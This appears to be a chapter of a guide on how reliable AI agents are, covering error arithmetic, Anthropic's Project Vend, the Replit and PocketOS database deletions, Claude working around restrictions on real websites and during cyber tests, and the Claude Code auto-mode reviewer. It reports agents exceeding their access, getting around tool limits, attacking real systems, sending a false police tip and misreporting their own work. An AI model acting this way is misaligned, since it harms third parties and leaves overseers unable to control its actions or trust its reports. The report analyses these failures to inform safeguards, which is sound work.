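A browsing study by the company Decodo, reported in September 2026, gave 45 agents up to two points for each of ten functions. The researchers first scored how clearly each vendor documented a function and then tested selected claims, according to Lagonsin's *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (2026). The top score of 18 out of 20, reported in TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* (2026), is therefore not a 90% success rate. The study is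 more useful on safeguards. Of the 17 agents that could run without an active user session, seven had no documented step for confirming an irreversible action.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail many long jobs. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. Suppose the invoice job takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of a run with no errors is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To finish 95% of its runs without an error, the agent could make only about one mistake in every thousand steps.

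The same arithmetic applies to repeated jobs. A daily job that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of going 20 days without a failure. If the bookkeeper runs the job every Monday instead, the chance of a full year without a failure is about 7%.

These figures hold only if one mistake spoils the run, but agents often notice and correct their mistakes. If the agent clicks the wrong menu, the next screenshot shows the wrong page and it can go back. If it repairs four out of five of its errors, only one step in 500 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of a successful 50-step run rises from 61% to about 90%. Improving how an agent checks its work can therefore help as much as reducing the number of mistakes it makes.

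An agent can only fix problems it notices. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a login test with a small model, Mistral Small.

When the test cut off the session partway through, the model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, because the login page had visibly come back. According to the post, it never reported the subtle failures. The test covered only one small model on one simple task, but the Center for AI Safety noticed that much stronger agents similarly tended to be too optimistic about their own work. Results improved when its testers added a separate agent to criticize each draft as a demanding client would.

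Other errors carry forward into later steps. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications, in which later stages depend on earlier decisions, figures and files. The best agent completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no agent completed a whole project. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks inside a full project than on the same subtasks alone. If the invoice agent puts the wrong Hartley on its list, it may then search the wrong emails and write an otherwise correct reminder to the wrong person. An agent that works for months, like the one in Anthropic's Project Vend, has even more time to build on a mistake.

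HandsOffBench is better evidence on this point than the Remote Labor Index because it compares the same subtasks in both settings. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which seems to contradict this, but the longer and shorter projects involved different kinds of work. An agent may write code in minutes that would take a person hours, and fail to transcribe a short piece of music, so the hours a person needs are a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

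### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some errors recur on every run, and an average success rate doesn't distinguish them from random failures. Suppose an accounting practice uses one agent to send reminders for 20 client firms every working day, and 95% of the runs succeed. If the failures fall at random, about seven of the firms will have none in 20 days. If they all come from one firm, where the agent confuses two customers called Hartley, that firm will get wrong reminders every day and the other 19 will have no failures.

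A recurring error does more harm to the client it affects, but it's easier to find and fix. The practice can correct it once, perhaps with a note in the agent's memory that the two Hartleys are different customers.

Researchers therefore distinguish succeeding at least once in k tries, written pass@k, from succeeding in all k, written pass^k. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, these probabilities are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. An agent with a 55% chance of success on every try, close to the best result on EverydayBench, would succeed at least once in five tries 98% of the time and in all five only 5% of the time. If instead it always succeeded on 55% of the tasks and always failed on the others, both figures would be 55%. EverydayBench results can't show which case is closer to the truth, because each configuration has only one scored run per task.

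Whether the agent passed OpenAI's concert-hall trials from January 2025 depends on how many successes are required. With both the detailed request and the vague one, it passes if one success in ten is enough and fails if it has to succeed every time.

One success is enough when somebody can compare the attempts and keep the best, as with a logo or a draft contract. But the firm can't choose among reminders it has already sent to Jo Hartley. For work that goes out every Monday, it needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time.

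An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 20 runs without a failure, so 20 clean Mondays are weak evidence that the true failure rate is much lower than 14%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 clean runs in a row.

That would take almost six years at one run every Monday, but the firm can finish much sooner by running the agent on copies of its accounts, changing the names, dates and payments each time. 張 reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost 17 cents a run on ShellBench. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50. Preparing the correct answers is harder. The bookkeeper has to work out who owes money in each version, and software can then compare the agent's lists with the bookkeeper's.

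## Project Vend: an agent running a shop for months

In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model worked for months, building each week on its own notes from the week before. Running an agent 300 times on copied accounts would measure how often it gets a single Monday right, but not what happens over months of such work.

### A fridge, an iPad and some money

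The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that had already tested models on a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, covers the first phase, which lasted about a month.

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it had a starting balance, was to make a profit and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web and pay Andon's staff by the hour to restock the fridge. Its emails to wholesalers went only to Andon, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

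The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow. Its later decisions therefore depended on these notes.

### How the shop lost money

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful items, but it was bad at business. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the US, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and then priced them below what it had paid.

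Employees also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. At that discount, an item that cost $8 and was priced at $10 would sell for $7.50. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and said it would drop the codes. Within days it was offering them again, which a test that ended with that conversation would have missed.

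The shop lost money overall. Anthropic published a chart of its declining net worth but no total for the loss.

### The meeting that never happened

On March 31, 2025, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

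The episode ended after Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but concedes the setup was somewhat deceptive. For example, Claudius was told it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

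The invented meeting did no damage and may have helped Claudius return to normal. But an agent that can record a false meeting in its notes could do the same with a balance, and it will rely on both later.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the second phase, describes newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and several new tools:

- The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item.
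- A customer database kept track of orders, deliveries and suppliers.
- A web browser let Claudius check prices and delivery times, but it still couldn't pay, so it had to go to a person before buying anything.
- Payment links let it collect a customer's money before placing the order.
- It could set reminders for itself.

Anthropic also made Claudius follow a procedure for new product requests, researching the price and delivery time before it answered. Its prices went up and its waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic.

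A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's chief executive. It set sales targets and was supposed to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and with those the shop gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Seymour refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one progress report, it listed sales of $2,649.20 against a $15,000 target but gave the shortfall as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

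Some mornings, staff found that Claudius and Seymour had been messaging each other all night about "eternal transcendence." Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A third agent, which made T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job. The section on agents working together covers controlled tests of supervising agents.

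By the end of the second phase, most of the loss-making weeks had disappeared, and the shop had expanded to New York and London. The Decoder described this as a path to profitability, which is fair, but Anthropic said the business still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items. Anthropic doesn't say whether the profits account for the cost of running the models or the staff time spent getting the agents out of trouble.

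### Better models or better procedures

Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so nobody can tell exactly how much each change contributed to the improvement. To find out, Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new procedures and the new models with the old ones.

Still, some of the fixes didn't need a better model. A payment link protects the shop from customers who never pay, whichever model is running it. Showing the model an item's purchase price makes it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Anthropic counts the required procedures among its most effective changes and credits better prompts with reducing the discounts. It was also lucky that employees got tired of asking for deals. Andon also bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes.

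The newer models were probably better at research and at using the browser, but they were still gullible. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire an employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

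Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried both setups in their own newsroom. Claudius passed on a claim from a forged document that the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. After the two discussed it, Seymour accepted the claim, and everything in the machine became free. A better model might have spotted the forgery, but it would be more dependable to have the software accept policy changes only from one manager's account, however convincing a forged document looks.

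### Successors in 2026

Andon Labs has since moved on to using agents in businesses with their own premises. *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* (Zinner, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and interviewed job applicants. Andon owns the legal entity, employs the staff and can replace the model. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona set up a café but couldn't get a BankID, the Swedish digital identity, because each one belongs to an individual person. Mona chose an electricity supplier partly because it didn't require a BankID, and a human logged in when one was unavoidable.

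Zinner doesn't say whether the shop or the café makes money. Zinner, whose own newsletter is partly the work of an agent, found only a handful of other long-running operations with public records. Companies have little reason to publish their agents' failures, so Anthropic's reports on a single fridge are more valuable than they would otherwise be.

In a shorter trial, Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as they could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). The agents earned nothing from customers and spent about $360 on purchases. Running the models cost about $2,800.

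One agent, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sold reviews of public code. When its email providers limited its messages, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices itself, to send strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. A firm would give its agent a narrower task than "make money," so these results are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do this, but they show how an agent can get around a limit on one tool by using another.

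### Nine days of watching six websites

Watching for something new is simpler than running a shop, and it's a large part of what people want always-on agents to do. Lorica reports a test in which four agents monitored six websites for nine days, and none caught much more than half of the new items.

The test came from AIMultiple, which calls itself a benchmarking lab for business AI and software and also sells services to companies. It deserves some weight because it measured the work over days rather than in one sitting. But it covered only six sites, so one that blocks bots or has an awkward layout could change the result considerably. The share of items caught also doesn't show how many false alarms the agents raised, or whether they missed items because they didn't look, misread the page or decided an item wasn't worth reporting.

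That last distinction matters for fixing the problem, because a better schedule will help an agent that never opened the page but not one that opened it and missed the item. To tell which happened, an operator could have an ordinary script save each page every hour and list the differences, then compare that list with the agent's visits and reports.

### Failures that take time to appear

Claudius's invented meeting with security is the clearest example of a false memory. To catch these, operators can require every note to name the message or record it came from, and have software reject any note whose source doesn't exist. This would have caught the invented meeting, but it wouldn't catch a note that misreports a real email.

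Claudius was supposed to make a profit, but it kept giving discounts to please its customers, even after announcing a new policy. A weekly comparison of its sales with its original instructions would have exposed the discounts within a week of their return. The agent that billed strangers switched to invoices when only its email was limited, so the firm would need to limit how many new people the agent could contact through all its tools combined.

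An agent may remember a fact after it has stopped being true. Genies, a company that built a test of memory over weeks and months, found recall to be one of the easier parts. The late-2025 models in its main test had much more trouble keeping up when users changed their plans or contradicted themselves. An agent can guard against this by storing a date with each fact and looking the fact up again before acting on it.

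**Idle costs.** Microsoft Research found that agents waiting for a change on a web page tend either to refresh it constantly, paying for the model each time, or to give up after a few attempts. One monitoring setup in *OpenClaw vs Hermes*, a collection of user reports, cost $0.50 an hour, or about $360 a month. The usual fix is a simple script that checks for changes and starts the model only when it finds one. A spending cap would limit any waste the script doesn't prevent. Zinner mentions an AI-run radio station that started with 20 euros and will close if the money runs out.

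An agent can stop working without alerting anyone. Almost every agent paused itself for most of the 72-hour trial, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. An agent on the user's own machine also stops when the machine does. When one user's Mac mini went offline for six hours, he compared it to losing his best friend (Fortune, 2026). A firm might not notice for weeks that its agent has stopped if the agent only sends a report when it finds something. A separate program can catch this by raising an alarm if a scheduled report doesn't arrive.

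### Two checks for the invoice agent

At the design firm, a Monday without any drafts could mean that every customer has paid or that the agent got stuck at the login page. The agent should send a short report after every run, even when nothing is overdue. For example, it might report that it read 143 open invoices, found six overdue and wrote six drafts. Ordinary code can compare the number of invoices read with the number open in the accounting application. If the agent missed the "next page" arrow and read only 50, the numbers won't match.

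A scheduled program then alerts the bookkeeper if no report has arrived by seven. It should run on a different computer, because on the agent's cloud computer it could stop at the same time as the agent.

The firm also needs to check for stale information just before it sends anything. Suppose the agent writes a reminder to Hartley & Sons on Monday and Hartley pays on Tuesday. If the bookkeeper gets to the drafts on Wednesday, the reminder will be wrong. When the bookkeeper presses Send, a short program should look up the invoice again and hold the email if the balance has changed. This check needs only read access to the accounts and no AI model. It will still miss a payment that has reached the bank but not the accounting application, so the bookkeeper should import the latest bank transactions before sending the reminders.

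## Deleted databases and a false police tip: harm without an attacker

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents with valid access deleted live databases while doing ordinary work. A coding agent writes and runs software, so it usually has more power over a company's systems than an agent that reads invoices and drafts emails. But an office agent can go wrong for the same reasons. It may have access its task doesn't need, and it may look for a way around an obstacle when it should stop and ask.

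### Replit's code freeze

Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app on Replit, which hosts software and provides an AI agent to write it. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. After nine days of working with the agent, he told it to "freeze" the code. When he came back, he found that the agent had erased the database, according to an article reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

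The database was also inside Replit, so the agent probably didn't need a separate password or token to reach it. Developers usually keep the production system, which holds the real data, separate from a development copy that they can safely break. In a July 20 post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable."

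The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still change the database. The wording may also have been unclear, because a freeze on code doesn't obviously cover data.

The agent's explanations don't settle whether it misread the instruction or ignored it. It told Lemkin that it had violated his explicit instructions, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and that it had "panicked instead of thinking," according to Tom's Hardware. But a model writes this kind of explanation afterward, from the text of the conversation, and can make it convincing whether or not it's true.

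The same agent wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work." He got his contacts back, but if he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the list by hand.

A Replit rollback also undoes everything after the chosen point, including the conversation with the agent, according to The Stack. Anyone investigating what went wrong should save a copy of the conversation first.

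After the deletion, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk (Fortune, 2025). Separate databases would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had still misread the instruction. The planning mode would let users freeze live code without relying on the model to follow instructions.

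### PocketOS and the token for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking their vehicles. On April 24, 2026, its Cursor coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes before release.

The agent then ran into a credential that didn't match. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in the AI Incident Database, says it set out to fix this "entirely on its own initiative" by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway. To do so, it used a token unrelated to its task.

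PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its programming interface, including deleting volumes. Heise's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane's complaint that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

A single request deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept with it. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this took nine seconds. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, and the token wasn't limited to staging, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so its customers went into the weekend without records of recent reservations and sign-ups.

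Railway's first messages suggested that the data was gone, but within days the company restored it from disaster backups at another site, which the agent's token couldn't reach. Railway also broadened its existing policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The policy evidently hadn't covered the agent's request.

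Most of these details come from Crane, who blames Cursor and Railway. His complaint about the token is reasonable, because a customer can't limit access that the provider doesn't describe. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway. A nightly copy at another provider would have limited the loss to a day's data.

### Claude on real websites

No one lost a database in the cases that Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, but they involved other people's websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types:

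- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the server belonged to a university, and that one of the restricted databases belonged to a state agency that charged a fee, which Claude didn't pay. Other cases involved federal and local government websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

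As Rijo points out, Anthropic didn't say how many cases it found, how many transcripts it searched or in what share of runs Claude did these things. It said that most of the behaviors were forms of "persistence," in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. "Most" refers only to the cases Anthropic found, so it doesn't show how often Claude works around restrictions.

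An office agent could easily do the same. Suppose the invoice agent can't export a list from the accounting site because the firm's plan doesn't include exports. The agent might start a free trial of a more expensive plan in the firm's name. It would then deliver the list on time, and the bookkeeper would learn about the trial from the next bill.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated it might have information about a real unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

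Unlike in the unpaid database search, Claude didn't have to get around anything to send the tip. The form was open to the public, and sending a tip is an obvious thing to do on that page. A sensible person would still have seen that an invented tip could mislead a murder investigation. But Anthropic had instructed the model to act on random live pages, so the design of the task was also at fault.

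Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. The police then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

Much of the delay probably comes from the order in which Anthropic searched its records. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, where models deliberately attack practice systems. Anthropic later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but looked for severe incidents first, so a single form from a browsing exercise was likely to be among the last things it found. The police had no reason to look for the tip because their spam filter had set it aside.

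According to Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, police objected that Anthropic hadn't told them about the tip for months. The department also said technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement, since unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families." Police officials have since met with Anthropic.

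Anthropic said all the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. The Philadelphia tip did little harm because the police had a spam filter that caught it. A more believable tip might have got past the filter and wasted detectives' time.

Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It has also built monitoring tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in its report. That's encouraging, though a tool usually does better on cases its developers already know about. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools work reliably.

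### Practice attacks on real systems

Anthropic's more severe incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

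Claude therefore had good reason to think its targets were fake. Its attack would have been proper in a sealed test, but it was harmful here because somebody had misconfigured the network.

This explanation works less well for a test the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was deliberately switched on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Its targets included a real software project.

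The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, so confusion about what was real can't fully explain the attacks in this test. The model also pursued its goal past the limits of the exercise.

### Which remedy fits which cause

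These incidents have different causes, and a remedy that would have prevented one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Incident | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads or ignores an instruction | Replit's code freeze | A production database that the agent can't change |
| The agent's access is broader than its task | PocketOS's deleted database | A token that works only for domain names |
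| A test reaches the real world | The Philadelphia tip and Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents | Copied websites and practice systems with no route to the internet |
| The agent pursues its goal past a limit | The state database search without payment | A monitor that blocks the action before it happens |

Most incidents have more than one cause. The PocketOS agent had a token that was too powerful, and it also went looking for a way around a failed credential. Fixing either problem would have saved the database. The token is easier to fix because Railway could do it with ordinary code, while nobody can yet guarantee that a model will stop when it meets an obstacle.

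### Checking what a token can do

PocketOS had tried to follow the rule of least privilege. Its token was intended for one narrow purpose, but Railway's servers did not enforce that limit and allowed the token to perform any action.

A firm can test for this before giving an agent any access. The bookkeeper could create a dummy invoice and try to change the amount using the agent's supposedly view-only login. If the change goes through, the login isn't view-only.

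The firm also has to look for other credentials the agent could find. A limited login doesn't help much if an old settings file on the same cloud computer contains a key with full access to the accounts. With Grok Bot, the key may be left over from another bot's job. The firm should cancel the key in the accounting application, since the bot may have a copy elsewhere even after the key is deleted from the computer.

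Narrow tokens wouldn't have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because anyone can fill in a public form without an account. To prevent such a tip, an operator has to limit which sites the agent can visit or require approval before it submits a form.

### Time to undo a mistake

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. With delayed deletion, the provider hides the data at once but keeps it for a set period, during which the customer can cancel the request. Crane was writing about the loss the next day, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough to save the database and spare his customers most of that weekend's disruption.

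The delay has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. If the design firm's agent deleted invoices from three years ago, the bookkeeper might not find out until the tax return was due, and a 48-hour delay would not help. For such records the firm needs older backups, perhaps one for each month.

It also needs to keep the backups where the agent can't delete them. That rules out the agent's cloud computer, and the bookkeeper's online storage if the agent is signed in there. It's better to have a scheduled program export the accounts every night to storage with a separate login. Somebody should also try restoring a copy now and then, because a company can make backups for years without noticing that they're incomplete.

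Delaying deletions doesn't protect against bad edits. If the agent replaces 200 due dates with the wrong ones, there is no pending deletion for the bookkeeper to cancel. An accounting application that keeps earlier versions of each record can restore the correct dates, provided the agent can't erase those versions. Restoring the whole database from the night before would also fix the dates, but would remove any correct entries made since.

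The firm can't take back an email, but it can hold each approved one for an hour before sending it, which gives the bookkeeper a chance to catch a mistake.

### Practicing without touching anything real

Anthropic could have prevented the Philadelphia tip by having Claude practice on saved copies of the web pages, where pressing Submit would not have sent the form to anyone. Saved copies take more work than live pages and go out of date, but nobody outside the company has to deal with the mistakes.

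Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents show how a rehearsal can go wrong. A model that is told it's offline may still be connected, and may be less careful because of what it was told. The network has to block the connection, and a person should check that it does before the test begins, for example by trying to open an outside website from the same machine. If the design firm rehearses on copied accounts, it should also confirm that the copies can't send email and have no working bank connection.

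### Noticing the damage

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could have interrupted the practice attacks on real systems, but it might not have caught the Philadelphia tip, since a browsing exercise on live pages has internet access by design.

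Searching old records is slower and finds damage only after it has happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity incidents and found three. Because it had overlooked a set of runs, it did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

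Few companies need a search on that scale. The design firm could set its accounting application to email the bookkeeper whenever someone deletes a record or changes bank details. Those alerts should go to an inbox the agent can't open, because it might otherwise archive them as routine notices while tidying.

The firm can also make it easier for the agent to stop. If the instructions ask only for a finished list, an agent that reaches a locked page has a reason to look for another way in. The bookkeeper could tell it that "I couldn't open the accounts" is an acceptable report, and that it must not use any login except the one for this job. The firm still needs the view-only login in case the model doesn't follow these instructions.

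## Claude Code: from human approval to automated review

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. In 2026 Anthropic gave most of those decisions to a second AI model, because users were approving nearly everything. The company has published detailed figures on both arrangements. Outside researchers have since tested the second model and found it much less reliable when the user's request is vague.

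### What users did with the prompts

The original rule made sense for a program that can delete a project or upload a password. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer still approves the other 99. The number of users who turned the requests off is more revealing. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule, similar to Grok Bot's "Always allow," that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered all Python programs, which can do almost anything.

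*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request showed the user a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### How oversight changes with experience

The best data on users' approval habits come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

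Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, but an agent that never pauses for permission also gives its user more chances to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the study doesn't show how often an interruption prevented harm.

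Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. More recently, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Much of that increase must come from removing the approval requests.

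These figures describe interactive Claude Code sessions, so they cover one company's customers, who are overwhelmingly writing software. A bookkeeper supervising an invoice agent may behave differently. The approval figures include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

### What the reviewing model sees

Anthropic calls its automated review auto mode. The agent can read files without review because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers keep earlier versions of their code and can undo a bad change. A model reviews most other actions, including commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to other agents.

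The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Software first removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade the reviewer that the user had already agreed. It also removes everything the agent has read, since a web page or file may contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

As with Chrome's reviewer, the drawback is missing information. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer's input doesn't show whose job that is. Anthropic accepted this because the reviewer did worse in tests when it was also given the agent's messages and the results of its actions. A version given only the actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

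To save time, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions this first check would block.

After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the limit. The user may never hear about the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it is running with nobody to ask, it ends the session.

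Auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and small teams in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, which people also use for ordinary office work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

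### Missed harm and false alarms

In Anthropic's original tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

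Suppose the reviewer checks 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. At these rates, it misses 1.7 of the harmful actions and blocks about four of the 990 harmless ones. It therefore blocks about 12 actions, a third of them by mistake. The user may not see any of these mistakes, because the agent tries another approach before anyone has to step in.

The quick first check would miss 0.7 of the ten harmful actions but stop 84 harmless ones. The longer reasoning removes 80 of these false alarms but lets through about one more harmful action.

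### Requests that don't state their limits

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague requests. In one task, the user asks for old experiment files to be deleted but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files.

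Claude Code's reviewer let through 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 allowed ones (37%). Codex's reviewer let through 93% of out-of-bounds actions, and Qwen Code's let through 80%. However, in 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products, the agent broke a rule that nobody had stated.

The researchers then added a statement of what the agent could touch, such as files in the test environment that belonged to a named person. When Claude Code's reviewer judged the same actions with these statements, it missed 8% and wrongly blocked 2%. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the statements, none of them proposed an out-of-bounds action.

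The table applies each set of error rates to the same 1,000 actions, counting out-of-bounds actions as harmful:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Harmful actions missed, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quick check only | 0.7 | 84 |
| Anthropic, full review | 1.7 | 4 |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 5.4 | 362 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 0.8 | About 20 |

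The last row is optimistic because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, and a real user would forget some. Still, adding a few sentences about limits is an easy improvement. "Chase the overdue invoices" is as vague as the requests in this test. The bookkeeper could add that the agent may write drafts only to addresses already in the accounts, must leave disputed invoices alone and must not change any record.

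### Would a person do better?

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as a primary way to keep an agent acting as its user wishes, and calls for confirmation before steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The results on vague requests support this view, since only the user can apply a limit they haven't stated. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, largely because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected.

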